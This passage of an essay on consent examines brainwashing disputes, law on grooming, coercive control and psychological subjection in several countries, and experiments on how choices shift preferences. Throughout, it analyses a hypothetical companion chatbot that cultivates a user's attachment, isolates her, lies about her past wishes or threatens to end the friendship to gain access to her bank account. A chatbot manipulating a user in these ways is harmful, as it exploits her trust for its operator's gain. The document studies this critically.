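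The board enclosed two outside reviews. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut complained that the report relied on anecdotes and weak research and offered no data for its claim that a significant percentage of members were clearly harmed. He noted that the dependence the report described could also arise between doctors and patients or parents and children.

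The board rejected a report, but it did not state in its memorandum that brainwashing is impossible or that converts choose freely. Fisher wrote that the field had no good, hard data, which is a problem for anyone who makes confident claims about these groups, including their defenders.

It is also unclear how finished the report was. In a late 1986 letter, reproduced under the title *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing* (1986), the APA was still hoping for a clean final copy with a complete list of references. Beit-Hallahmi called the text he reviewed in February 1987 a draft. Missing references could explain some of the unsupported statements, but not the reasoning Fisher objected to.

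Meanwhile, the APA had signed a brief in a California lawsuit over the Unification Church's recruiting. The brief argued that Singer's theory was not a meaningful scientific concept. The APA soon withdrew its name, explaining that it did not mean to endorse the opposite view and might later agree with the brief. Jensen concluded that the APA withdrew to wait for the task force's report. He dated the APA's rejection of that report to October 1988, although the board's memorandum is from May 1987.

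### David Molko's twelve days

The California lawsuit concerned David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate who was waiting at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979 when two strangers invited him to dinner. Mosk (1988) recounts the plaintiffs' evidence in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn*. Molko asked whether the strangers had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner, they persuaded him to visit a farm, where he spent his days in lectures, exercise and group discussion, and someone went with him wherever he walked. When he asked to go home, they told him he was free to take a bus at three in the morning but urged him to stay.

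On the twelfth day, a member told Molko that the group was part of the Unification Church. She said they had hidden this because people who had heard bad things about the Church tended not to listen. Molko was angry and confused, but he stayed for several more weeks of training, gave the Church $6,000 and became a member. About six months after he first met the group, deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him outside his bar examination, and after three days in a motel he left the Church.

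Molko and Tracy Leal sued the Church for fraud. Leal was 19 when members recruited her at a bus station, and they waited 22 days to tell her who they were. For the purposes of the hearing, the Church conceded that its members had lied, but it argued that the lies no longer mattered because both plaintiffs knew the truth before they joined. Molko and Leal replied that by then the Church's intense persuasion had made them incapable of refusing.

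The California Supreme Court ruled that a jury could hear the fraud claims, without deciding which of them was right. The jury could also hear Molko's claim that the Church had obtained his $6,000 through undue influence, which is the unfair use of another person's trust or dependence. Japanese law on donations and French law on psychological subjection also address gifts of this kind. The California court rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment. She had been physically free to leave but had come to believe that her family would be damned if she did, and the court held that the constitution protects such religious warnings.

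Mosk distinguished Molko from a novice who enters a monastery. The novice may face equally intense pressure to change, but he knows what he is entering. This is like Ana agreeing on the first day to let the company try to make her attached to its system. The court considered a proposal to require missionaries to get informed consent before trying to convert anyone, but thought it would burden religion more than letting people sue for fraud.

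The deception is the most convincing part of the case against the Church, because it would be wrong even if nobody had brainwashed Molko. The court's account of the harm is less convincing. Mosk wrote that many people subjected to coercive persuasion develop serious psychiatric disorders, but he relied mainly on a 1977 law review article. Fisher had found no data for a similar claim in the task force's report. The Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting* quotes the dissenting judge, Carl West Anderson, who feared that the ruling would draw courts into judging the truth of religious beliefs.

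In an earlier California case, *Katz*, parents sought control over adult children who wanted to remain members. An appeal court refused, because forcing them out would have attacked their beliefs directly. The two decisions are compatible, because a church's lying to get someone's agreement may be a reason to let him recover his money without giving his parents a right to remove him by force.

### Singer's testimony in a fraud trial

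Two years after *Molko*, Singer's theory was at issue in the criminal case where Jensen wrote his account of brainwashing. Prosecutors charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining money from shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and partly blamed the Church of Scientology for his state of mind. He wanted Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe to testify about how the Church had influenced him. The government objected that he had joined only in 1986, after most of the alleged crimes, but Fishman said he had been a member since 1979.

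Judge Jensen excluded Singer and Ofshe's testimony on thought reform. At the time, federal courts required an expert's theory to be generally accepted in the relevant field, and Jensen found that the claim that groups can overcome free will without physical force or threats was not. Many respectable psychologists and sociologists supported Singer and Ofshe, but as many opposed them. Jensen also quoted Lifton, who thought that the law was not the best way to deal with cults. According to the International Cultic Studies Association (ICSA), other judges later relied on Jensen's opinion.

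Jensen saw no agreed way to measure the point at which pressure without force defeats free will, which Singer and Ofshe claimed they could identify. Jensen illustrated the problem with an example from one of the briefs in *Molko*. Nearly everyone hands over money to a mugger who holds a knife to their throat, but only some people give to a harmless beggar, so it is hard to say that the beggar overpowered those who gave.

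The comparison counts against the claim that the influence was irresistible, but consent can be invalid for other reasons. A beggar who falsely says he is collecting for a hospital has no right to the money, even though he does not overpower his donors. *Fishman* also concerned whether a man could escape blame for defrauding others, and someone could be fully responsible for that crime and still have been deceived into giving his savings to a church.

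### The cost of leaving

In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that brainwashing explains why some members find it so hard to leave a group, not how groups recruit them. He thought critics of the brainwashing theory had therefore been testing the wrong claim. On his account, a charismatic group can reshape a committed member's beliefs and sense of self until leaving seems unbearable, even though nobody would stop her. The 90% of Barker's guests who never joined are not evidence against this account, because they never went through that process.

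Leal's fear for her family is one example of what can make leaving hard. A member may also have no savings, no recent work experience and no friends outside the group. Fear and these more ordinary obstacles can both keep her in the group, but they raise different questions about consent. If she would leave if she had somewhere to live, her preferences may not have changed, and she resembles Vasanti, who stayed with a violent husband because she had nowhere better to go. The group may have changed what she wants if she would stay even with a house and a job waiting for her.

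The psychologist Dick Anthony replied to Zablocki in 2001 that his theory was the old Cold War theory in more careful language, and that Lifton's and Schein's research did not support it. Richardson's critique, though not a reply to Zablocki, contains a related objection. The religious movement now called The Family had more than 57,000 recruits over 25 years but only about 3,000 adult members at the end, so even if leaving was very hard, a great many people still left.

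Zablocki could answer that only some members undergo the full process, but his theory would then need a way to identify them before anyone knows who will stay. If the only sign that someone has been brainwashed is that she does not leave, the theory cannot explain why she stays. Barker later found that a large majority of the first group of children raised in the Unification Church had left it, which is also a problem for any claim that the process is permanent.

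Many commitments outside religious movements are also hard to leave. A long marriage, a career in the army or a monastic vow can change people until they can hardly imagine another life. A member who says her vows are worth what she gave up for them may still be right. Anthony and the sociologist Thomas Robbins pointed out that Lifton and Schein had themselves struggled to separate acceptable from unacceptable influence. In an early law review article, Robbins insisted that committed members have rights and may reasonably defend their commitment.

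Recent books have not ended the disagreement. The psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale, in *Dark Persuasion* (2021), treats coercive persuasion as a real danger and traces its history from Pavlov to social media. The sociologist Massimo Introvigne, in *Brainwashing: Reality or Myth?* (2022), rejects brainwashing as an explanation of why people join new religions. The historian Rebecca Lemov, in *The Instability of Truth* (2025), takes the idea seriously and extends it to digital technology. These are mainly works of history and argument. To test Zablocki's claim, researchers would need to follow recruits for years, ask them repeatedly what they wanted and what they would lose by leaving, and compare them with people in other demanding ways of life.

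Even if such a study found that members would lose a great deal by leaving, we would still have to ask who created those losses and what the member agreed to. Suppose a woman joins a religious community knowing its rules, makes close friends there over ten years and then gives it her inheritance. Losing her friends would hurt, but this alone is no reason to think the gift invalid. Now suppose the leaders tell her that her friends will never speak to her again unless she gives the money. They are using a loss that they control to get her agreement, much as Parfit would be if he asked for a house in return for the next injection. Ana would be in a similar position if the chatbot threatened to end their friendship unless she gave it access to her bank account.

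## Grooming, coercive control and psychological subjection in law

The California court in David Molko's case declined to require missionaries to get informed consent before trying to convert someone. Legislators and judges elsewhere have been more willing to examine the relationship that led to an agreement, usually without taking sides in the scientific dispute about brainwashing.

Some laws punish a pattern of conduct regardless of what the other person agreed to, while others remove the legal effect of an agreement. For example, a man may go to prison for controlling his wife, but the loan guarantee she signed for him stays in force until a civil court cancels it.

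No law can prove a moral theory about consent. Until 1991, English courts generally held that a woman permanently consented to sex with her husband by marrying him, so he could not be guilty of raping her. The House of Lords then changed what courts would enforce, but husbands who forced their wives to have sex had been wronging them all along. Lawmakers also need rules that police can investigate and juries can apply, so they may draw a line at a birthday or a job title where there is no moral line. Court judgments are still useful because judges and juries have had to decide about real relationships, sometimes after reading years of messages.

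### Grooming before any abuse takes place

Grooming is building trust, affection or dependence to obtain compliance later, usually sexual. In England and Wales, section 15 of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes it a crime for an adult who has been in contact with a child under 16 to meet the child, or travel to a meeting, intending to commit a sexual offence. According to the Act's official notes, the section covers adults who gain a child's trust through meetings, phone calls or the internet. The original offence required at least two earlier contacts. A 2008 amendment, in a schedule headed *Sexual offences*, extended it to cases in which the child travels to meet the adult. Since April 2017 it has also been a crime to send a child a sexual communication, as the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA) notes.

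An adult can therefore commit the section 15 offence before he touches the child. Each of his messages may look innocent by itself, and the child's eagerness to meet him is no defence. But punishing preparation works here only because the law already forbids what the groomer plans to do. If a company befriends an adult to ask for her bank details, its plan is objectionable only if something is wrong with the befriending or with the consent it hopes to get, and a law against preparation would not determine which.

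A 17-year-old can legally consent to sex with most adults, but under section 16 of the same Act, a teacher at her school commits an offence if he has sex with her, even if she started the relationship. The prosecution does not have to prove that his position influenced her.

### Apparent consent after grooming

In a rape trial, prosecutors usually have to prove that the complainant did not consent. This is true even if she was 14, since sex with a child of that age is a separate offence. Under section 74 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a person consents if she "agrees by choice, and has the freedom and capacity to make that choice".

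The Court of Appeal considered grooming in *R v Robinson* (2011), which concerned a 12-year-old girl. Lord Justice Elias observed that many seducers succeed with gifts, insincere compliments and false promises, and that their success does not always show a lack of consent. But he upheld the conviction because the girl may have been too young to understand the full significance of what was happening, and a jury could conclude that she had gone along with acts she did not want.

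In *R v Ali* (2015), the prosecution said that a group of men had targeted girls and groomed them until they complied. The men replied that the girls had plainly consented. Lord Justice Fulford agreed with Elias that grooming does not necessarily invalidate consent. But he said it can make a vulnerable or immature person so dependent that she merely acquiesces, and that she may be unable to tell at the time whether she is acquiescing or agreeing. Prosecutors therefore don't always need the complainant to testify that she did not consent. The jury should normally decide whether she consented, unless the evidence clearly shows that she did.

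The Court of Appeal's *Regina v David Taylor* (2022) is the hardest application of this reasoning. Taylor was the deputy head of a boarding school for children with behavioural problems. A former pupil, whom the court called C, described sex with him in the early 1990s, when she was between 14 and 16. He was 26 years older than her. Giving evidence in her forties, she insisted that she had said yes and known what she was doing. The jury convicted Taylor of raping her, and the court upheld the verdict. It held that a complainant's assertion that she consented is weighty evidence, but that an abuser can lead his victim to perceive her acquiescence as consent. The jury could also consider C's vulnerability, Taylor's authority over her, and other girls' accounts of similar approaches.

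*R v Stuart Allen Gray* (2025), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a man in his fifties who befriended a girl whose devout parents had schooled her at home in a remote area. Gray told her that they were both angels, that she would die at 23 without his protection, and that his angels would take revenge if she hurt him. He abused her from when she was 13. At 16 she moved in with him, and full intercourse began. When his lawyer suggested at trial that this had been consensual, she disagreed, saying she would not have been there without the things he had made her believe. The court stressed that nobody disputed her capacity. The prosecution argued that grooming had removed her freedom to choose, and the jury convicted Gray of rape.

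The Court of Appeal had used similar reasoning in *C v R* (2012), which concerned a stepdaughter who appeared to consent after she turned 16. According to Mental Health Law Online, the court held that the jury could find that her consent was not real because her stepfather had dominated and controlled her since childhood.

These judgments give less support than they may seem to for the view that consent cannot rest on a cultivated desire. *Ali* treats grooming as evidence that someone submitted without really agreeing, but it does not say that agreement is invalid when grooming made the person truly want to agree. Gray's victim also had reason to fear death and angelic revenge, so attachment was not the only thing keeping her with him. Elias's remarks about seducers suggest that English law would be slow to invalidate an adult's consent merely because someone had cynically won her over.

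### Abuse of trust in Canada

Canada's Criminal Code has a more direct rule, under which there is no consent to sexual activity if the accused induced the complainant to take part "by abusing a position of trust, power or authority". The prosecution must show that the accused abused a relationship of trust, not merely that one existed, and that the abuse led to the agreement.

The Supreme Court of Canada applied the rule to adults in *R v Snelgrove* (2019). An on-duty police officer had driven a drunk woman home and had sex with her. A jury acquitted him, but the judge had not told the jurors to consider whether he had abused his position. The Court agreed that he should face a new trial. It adopted an Ontario judge's explanation that someone in a position of trust can obtain apparent consent by using the personal feelings and confidence the relationship created, without the coercion that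 exercising authority implies.

The Canadian rule on abuse of trust comes closer than *Ali* to the problem of cultivated desire, because the feelings that lead to the agreement may be sincere. If a therapist spends a year winning a client's love and then uses it to persuade her to have sex with him, a court can look at how he used her trust and need not find that she secretly did not want to. The rule covers only sexual activity and leaves courts to decide what counts as abuse.

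In *Norberg v Wynrib* (1992), a Canadian civil case that resembles Parfit's example of the drug, a doctor knew that his patient was addicted to painkillers and supplied them in return for sex. All six judges who decided the appeal held him liable, but for different reasons. Three thought her consent had no legal effect because he had exploited the inequality between them. One thought she had consented, but that he had failed in his duty to treat her addiction. The other two relied on a doctor's duty to put a patient's interests first. A court can therefore hold an influencer responsible without settling whether the other person's consent was valid.

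### Coercive control as a crime

Coercive control is a pattern of conduct that isolates, monitors and subordinates a partner or relative over time. The American sociologist Evan Stark popularized the idea in a 2007 book. He argued that police and courts treated domestic abuse as a series of assaults and overlooked the control that held the relationship together. He told an English court in 2019, according to HuffPost UK, that coercive control is designed "to subjugate and dominate, not merely to hurt". The abuser frightens his partner and takes away the money, friends and freedoms she would need to refuse him. She may then comply with a demand made without a threat, because he has already made refusal impractical.

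Section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* made this pattern a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The prosecution must prove four things:

- The defendant repeatedly or continuously behaved in a controlling or coercive way.
- The two people had a personal connection, such as marriage, an intimate relationship or a family tie.
- The behaviour had a serious effect. Either the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or she suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted her daily life.
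- The defendant knew or ought to have known that it would have this effect.

A defendant who did not make the victim fear violence has a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable. The original version of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* covered former partners and relatives only if they lived with the victim. A wider definition without that condition dates from 5 April 2023, according to *Controlling and Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* (Odysseos, 2023).

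Section 76 does not mention consent. A husband cannot avoid liability by showing that his wife agreed to each of his rules, but a conviction does not cancel anything she signed. The section also does not cover some forms of domination. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is neither frightened nor distressed, so her husband would not commit this offence even if she had given up her own interests completely.

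Scotland's law, in force since April 2019, could reach further because prosecutors don't have to show that the behaviour caused harm. They must show a course of abusive behaviour towards a partner or former partner that a reasonable person would think likely to cause that person physical or psychological harm. Abusive behaviour includes making a partner dependent or subordinate, isolating them from friends and monitoring their daily activities. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

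In Australia, New South Wales has criminalised coercive control of a current or former intimate partner since July 2024, but only if the defendant intended to coerce or control. The offence may therefore not cover someone who isolates a partner out of anxiety or jealousy without planning to dominate her. Queensland followed in May 2025 with an offence that also covers family members and informal carers. Ireland has had a coercive control offence since 2019.

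Police in England and Wales recorded more than 40,000 cases of controlling or coercive behaviour in the year to March 2024, but only a small fraction of recorded cases end in conviction. The offence is hard to prove because the prosecution has to show that many small acts form a pattern, often relying on testimony from someone the defendant has isolated from potential witnesses.

### What the Challen appeal decided

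Stark was giving evidence for Sally Challen, who had killed her husband with a hammer in 2010 after 31 years of marriage. A jury convicted her of murder. Her lawyers explained in Counsel magazine that they wanted the appeal court to consider how a relationship and society can entrap a person, whereas courts had tended to focus on separate incidents of violence and their psychological effects.

In *Challen* (2019), the Court of Appeal quashed Challen's conviction because a psychiatrist had since diagnosed two disorders that the jury had not heard about. Coercive control might help explain how those disorders affected her. But the court held that coercive control "as such is not a defence to murder", declined to receive Stark's evidence, and took no view on whether Challen had been a victim. The judgment was therefore much narrower than the recognition of coercive control that campaigners welcomed.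 The court ordered a retrial, but in June 2019 prosecutors accepted her guilty plea to manslaughter on the ground of diminished responsibility, and the judge sentenced her to nine years and four months, as Solicitors Journal reports.

Two months before his death, Challen's husband agreed to take her back if she accepted a post-nuptial agreement on unfavourable terms. A solicitor urged caution, but she agreed because she felt she could not live without him. The appeal did not concern the validity of that agreement, which would have been a matter for a civil court.

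English civil courts can cancel gifts and contracts obtained by undue influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman who had joined an Anglican sisterhood that required poverty and obedience gave her property to its superior. The rules also forbade members to seek outside advice without the superior's permission. The judges found no deception and no pressure beyond the vows and rules themselves, but thought she could have reclaimed what was left of the property if she had acted promptly. Most of them held that she had waited too long, because she sued about six years after leaving. The novice whom Mosk contrasted with Molko could therefore know what she was joining and still recover a gift she made inside.

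### Psychological subjection in France

French lawmakers considered an offence of "mental manipulation" in 2000, but churches and civil liberties groups objected that it could threaten ordinary religious life. Parliament instead extended the existing offence of abusing someone's weakness to cover people in a state of psychological or physical subjection. It did so in the About-Picard law of 12 June 2001, named after its sponsors. The subjection must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques likely to impair judgement. The defendant must also have exploited that subjection to lead the person into an act or omission that seriously harmed them.

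In a notorious case that involved no church, Thierry Tilly persuaded eleven members of an aristocratic French family, the de Védrines, that enemies were plotting against them. Over several years they cut themselves off from outsiders, shut themselves in their country house and handed over about 4.5 million euros. They were educated adults from three generations, and neither youth nor illness explains their behaviour. A court in Bordeaux convicted Tilly in 2012.

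Under the 2001 law, prosecutors had to show that the defendant exploited the victim's subjection. A law of 10 May 2024 also made it a crime to place or keep someone in subjection, but only if this seriously damages her health or leads her into a seriously harmful act or omission. Someone who breaks down a follower's judgement until she becomes ill can now be guilty even if he never asks her for anything.

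Under a separate rule in France's Civil Code, a court can annul a contract if one party abused the other's dependence on him to obtain a promise she would not otherwise have made, and gained a manifestly excessive advantage from it. The size of the benefit therefore matters as well as how he obtained it.

### A Japanese donor's promise not to sue

Japan's most important recent case concerned a woman born in 1929 who began studying the Unification Church's doctrines in her seventies. The Church taught that resentful spirits cause illness and divorce, and that donations could free people from them. Her sister had died young, her daughter had divorced and her husband was seriously ill. Between 2005 and 2010 she donated more than 100 million yen, some of it from selling her land. She deposited the rest of the proceeds with an organisation of followers, which used the money to make further donations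 and pay her living expenses.

In August 2015 she told her eldest daughter about the donations, and then told a follower she had done so. That November, when she was 86 and living alone, followers drafted a promise that she would never seek repayment or damages. They drove her to a notary, who certified the document, and then they filmed her confirming her decision. Six months later, doctors found that dementia had left her in need of a guardian. In 2017 she sued, and her daughter continued the case after her death.

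The Tokyo High Court dismissed the claim, but in July 2024 the Supreme Court of Japan held that the promise was contrary to public policy and therefore void. The court considered the woman's age and circumstances, the Church's psychological influence on her over ten years, and the followers' control of the whole process. It also considered that she had given up any chance to recover a very large sum and received nothing in return. Hayashi, a lawyer who analysed the decision in a Nihon University law journal, notes that the court gave more weight to how her will was formed than to her formal agreement.

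The notary and the video would normally be good evidence of consent, but the court treated them as part of the followers' plan. A company that relied on a recording of Ana cheerfully granting access to her account would face a similar difficulty, since the recording could not show how she came to want to grant it.

The Supreme Court held that the High Court had been wrong to look mainly for specific threats and should have considered together the donor's circumstances, her relationship with the Church and the effect on her livelihood. It did not decide whether the Church had solicited the donations illegally. The High Court reconsidered the case in December 2025, found the solicitation illegal and ordered the Church to pay more than 64 million yen, according to NHK.

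The Supreme Court referred to the *Act on Preventing Unjust Solicitation of Donations by Corporations* (2022). Japan's parliament passed this law after the former prime minister Shinzo Abe was assassinated by a man whose mother had gone bankrupt, allegedly because of her donations to the Church. *The Act on the Prevention of Malicious Donation Solicitations by Organizations enacted* (Yoshida, 2023) reports that the law passed nine days after the cabinet approved it. Article 3 requires organisations to take care not to suppress a donor's free will or make it hard for her family to maintain their standard of living. Other articles prohibit particular methods of solicitation and let donors cancel some gifts.

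The Japanese judgment is strong evidence that a court can void an agreement without finding a threat or a lie. It is weaker evidence about how a court would treat a healthy adult's cultivated desire, because the donor was very old and probably already impaired, and had promised something almost nobody would promise.

### The facts that courts look for

| Law | Facts about the influence | What else matters | Legal result |
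|---|---|---|---|
| *R v Ali*, England and Wales | Youth or vulnerability, and dependency that the groomer created | Whether she really agreed | No consent, so the sex may be rape |
| Canada's Criminal Code | Abuse of trust, power or authority | Whether the abuse induced her agreement | No consent to the sexual activity |
| Section 76, England and Wales | Repeated control in a close relationship | Fear or serious distress | Punishment |
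| French law of 2001 | Subjection caused by pressure or techniques | Exploitation leading to serious harm | Punishment |
| Japan's 2024 judgment | Age, long psychological influence and followers' control of the process | Great loss with nothing in return | Promise void |

Dependence matters under all these laws, though they describe it differently. A long pattern usually makes the case stronger, as in *Gray*, but the police officer in *Snelgrove* had met the woman only that night. Isolation is seldom a formal requirement, but it helps to explain why nobody challenged the influence. Gray's victim lived in the countryside, and a sister in another case could not take outside advice. A benefit to the influencer can suggest a motive, but section 76 applies even to someone who gains nothing.

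Most of these laws also require harm or a very unequal bargain. Philosophers separate a person's welfare from whether she consented, but courts have practical reasons to consider both. A large loss is evidence that something went wrong with the decision, and it justifies the trouble and intrusion of a trial.

Ana would struggle to use most of these laws. Section 76 covers close relationships between people, and the company is neither her partner nor her relative. Canada's rule is limited to sex. If six months of friendly conversation had led her to hand over her savings, a claim for undue influence would be more promising, especially if the chatbot had discouraged her from talking to anyone else. If she had lost nothing and the chatbot had never isolated her, a court would have little reason to intervene, apart from whatever the newer laws on companion chatbots require.

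### Vague words and second thoughts

Critics complain that people cannot know in advance what such laws forbid. Section 76 does not define "controlling" or "coercive", and "techniques likely to impair judgement" could describe a rousing sermon or an effective advertisement. Defenders reply that the prosecution must also prove a serious effect, and that Scottish law lists the kinds of behaviour that count. In *Taylor*, the Court of Appeal conceded that "grooming" is an imprecise term, but explained that the jurors did not have to decide whether it applied; they had to be sure that C had not truly consented.

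That answer moves the vagueness from "grooming" to "true consent". Judges in these cases contrast real, proper or genuine consent with acquiescence, without saying how much influence turns consent into acquiescence. Juries can probably agree about a deputy head and a vulnerable 14-year-old, but they would have more trouble agreeing about two adults, one of whom had patiently charmed the other.

Another worry is that people often reinterpret a relationship after it ends badly, and a donor who loses her faith may come to think that she never gave freely. Courts respond by judging a person's state of mind at the time of the act, preferably from records made then. In *Gray*, the police found thousands of messages going back to 2012, so the jury did not have to rely on the victim's memory. The Japanese court had less evidence and partly inferred the donor's condition in November 2015 from a diagnosis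 the following May. Time limits also help, as *Allcard* shows, but they are hard on people who need years to recognise what happened to them.

The most serious complaint is that these laws disrespect people's choices. In *Taylor*, a jury rejected a middle-aged woman's account of her own consent. If an abuser can make his victim mistake acquiescence for consent, her denial counts for little, and it is hard to see what she could say to prove she had agreed. The court's best answer is that the jury had evidence independent of her interpretation, such as Taylor's position and his treatment of other girls. She had also been a child at the time.

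In *Bitter Winter*, Introvigne makes a similar complaint about the Japanese donor, arguing that she gave freely and tried to stop her daughter from reclaiming the money, and that the Supreme Court sided with the daughter. But the donor was the original claimant, though she already needed a guardian by then and it is unclear how far the lawsuit was her own idea. The Church also invoked religious freedom when the government sought to dissolve it as a legal body. The Supreme Court made the dissolution final in June 2026, Jiji Press reports. The court reasoned that the order removes the Church's legal status but does not prohibit or restrict its followers' religious acts.

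Lord Justice Lindley gave an older reply to this complaint in *Allcard*. He thought the law should protect people from being victimised by others, but should not rescue them from their own folly. His distinction is persuasive when the influencer's conduct was clearly wrong, but it is less helpful in a case like Ana's, where people disagree about whether befriending her was wrong.

Cancelling an agreement usually respects a person's choices more than punishing the influencer does. Once the Japanese court voided the promise, the donor's side could sue or leave the money with the Church. English prosecutors, by contrast, charged Taylor even though C never complained. If a court held that Ana's consent to the chatbot's access was void, the company would have to stop reading her messages, but she could get advice, think it over and give permission again.

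## Experiments on how preferences shift and when people think consent counts

A court usually examines a relationship after it has gone wrong, and has to guess what the victim would have wanted had the relationship never happened. Psychologists can randomly assign people to two groups, treat the groups differently and compare what each wants afterwards. They can also ask ordinary people when a "yes" counts as consent.

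### Liking a poster more after choosing it

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. In its usual form, a participant rates a set of items, such as posters or music albums, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. She typically rates the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent attitudes. Having turned down a poster she likes makes her uncomfortable, and liking it less removes the discomfort.

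Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the experiment can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose Mia and Ruth each rate a harbour poster and a garden poster 7 out of 10. Ratings are never perfectly accurate, and Mia's true liking is 8 for the harbour and 6 for the garden, while Ruth's is the reverse. Each woman chooses the poster she prefers, and her later ratings happen to be accurate, so her rating of the chosen poster rises to 8 and her rating of the other falls to 6.

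| | Harbour before | Harbour after | Garden before | Garden after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, who chose the harbour | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Ruth, who chose the garden | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Neither woman has changed her mind, and each poster's average rating is still 7. The choices only revealed a difference that the earlier ratings had missed. But researchers using Brehm's method compare chosen posters with rejected ones. In that comparison, ratings rose from 7 to 8 for the chosen posters and fell from 7 to 6 for the rejected ones, as dissonance theory predicts.

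Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in an experiment with four-year-olds. A child who had chosen sticker A over sticker B then chose between B and a third sticker, C. She had earlier seemed to like all three equally. Children took B only 37% of the time, and the experimenters concluded that rejecting B had made them like it less. But a child who prefers A to B must rank the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB. B ranks above C in only one of these orders, so about a third of the children should take B even if their preferences never change.

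### Measuring the effect of choosing

To measure how much of the usual result comes from this error, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. The students also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them before the second ranking and half after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places further apart among students who chose before the second ranking and 1.75 places among those who chose after it. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 places further apart among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 places among those who chose after it, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

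Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's proof does not hold in general, because people with fixed preferences can show the opposite pattern. It does hold when the two items start with equal ratings, as in Mia and Ruth's case. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agree that researchers should stop using Brehm's design but think the older results are still informative.

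Other researchers avoided the problem by making sure participants' tastes could not affect their choices. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and colleagues in which people thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen had actually shown nonsense letters. People later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked, but their ratings did not change when a computer made the choice. The effect was weak and was significant only under a lenient statistical test.

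Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with Chen and Risen's objection and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of the traditional experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that also dealt with the objection, with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 and no evidence that a bias towards publishing positive results explained it. Choosing therefore seems to change preferences, though less than psychologists believed for fifty years.

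If so, Ana's earlier choices, such as letting the chatbot see her calendar, may have made her slightly more willing to share other information. But these experiments mostly concern choices between things people like about equally, whereas Ana went from refusing access to her bank account to gladly granting it. A shift of one or two places in a ranking of art prints is poor evidence that choosing alone could change her mind that much.

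### Arguing for the other side

Researchers also study dissonance by having people argue for something they oppose. In an experiment that Croyle and Cooper published in 1983, students who were against banning alcohol on campus wrote essays in favour of a ban. Students who were reminded that they could refuse became more favourable to the ban than those who were simply told to write. According to dissonance theory, students who had no choice could blame the experimenter for what they wrote, while the others had to reconcile the essay with their own opinion. The effect was very large, at 2.40 standard deviations, but the study had only 30 participants in three groups.

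In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran an improved version of the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They found no significant difference in attitudes between people who felt free to refuse and people who did not. But people who argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay.

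This counts against the traditional explanation, in which the feeling of free choice is central. Arguing for a position may still make people more favourable to it, perhaps because they persuade themselves with the reasons they come up with. A chatbot could use this by asking Ana to list the advantages of letting it manage her money. If the replication is right, reminding her that she need not answer would do little to protect her.

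### Failure and sour grapes

*Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Pedersen, 2020) summarises six experiments in which Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested sour grapes directly with 1,304 people. In most of the experiments, participants took a practice version of a cognitive test and received good or poor feedback at random. Those who received poor feedback placed less value on doing well in future. Because the feedback was random, differences in ability or ambition cannot explain the result.

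Much like the teacher who lied to the music lover about her talent, the experimenters made success seem less likely, and people cared less about it. But an important measure was how people predicted they would feel if they succeeded, and someone who has just done badly may play down a goal to save face. Elster would also want to know whether people went back to valuing the goal once success seemed possible again.

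People may adjust to political events in a similar way. Kay, Jimenez and Jost's *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) reports two studies in which people changed how desirable they considered a future event according to how likely it seemed. The participants were not responsible for the events, so they had no choice of their own to justify.

### Choices people never made

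Choice-blindness experiments give clearer evidence that a preference can shift without the person noticing why. A participant picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter later presents the other face as the one she picked. Many participants miss the switch and even give reasons for a choice they did not make.

Johansson and colleagues (2013) then showed participants the same pairs again. After the false feedback, participants more often chose the faces they had originally rejected, and they rated those faces as more attractive when they saw them individually at the end of the experiment. Chen and Risen's objection has less force here because the feedback, not the participants' taste, determined which face counted as chosen. But people who miss a switch may be those who had little preference between the faces to begin with.

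The new preference partly depends on a false belief about what the person used to prefer, so the feedback may be a covert influence in Colburn's sense. A chatbot that remembers every conversation could similarly tell Ana, falsely, that she said last month she wanted help with her bills. She might believe this, think of reasons for wanting help and come to want it. The lie would then be a reason to doubt her consent.

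None of these experiments shows that such shifts last. Johansson and colleagues measured attractiveness within a single experiment. Sharot and colleagues retested some of their participants three years after a free-choice experiment, but Izuma and Murayama point out that Sharot's team did not report a significant difference from the control condition at the three-year test. Small shifts might add up over six months of daily conversation, or each might fade before the next one. We cannot tell which from experiments with posters and faces, though trials that follow chatbot users for weeks come closer to testing this.

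### Agreement obtained by a lie

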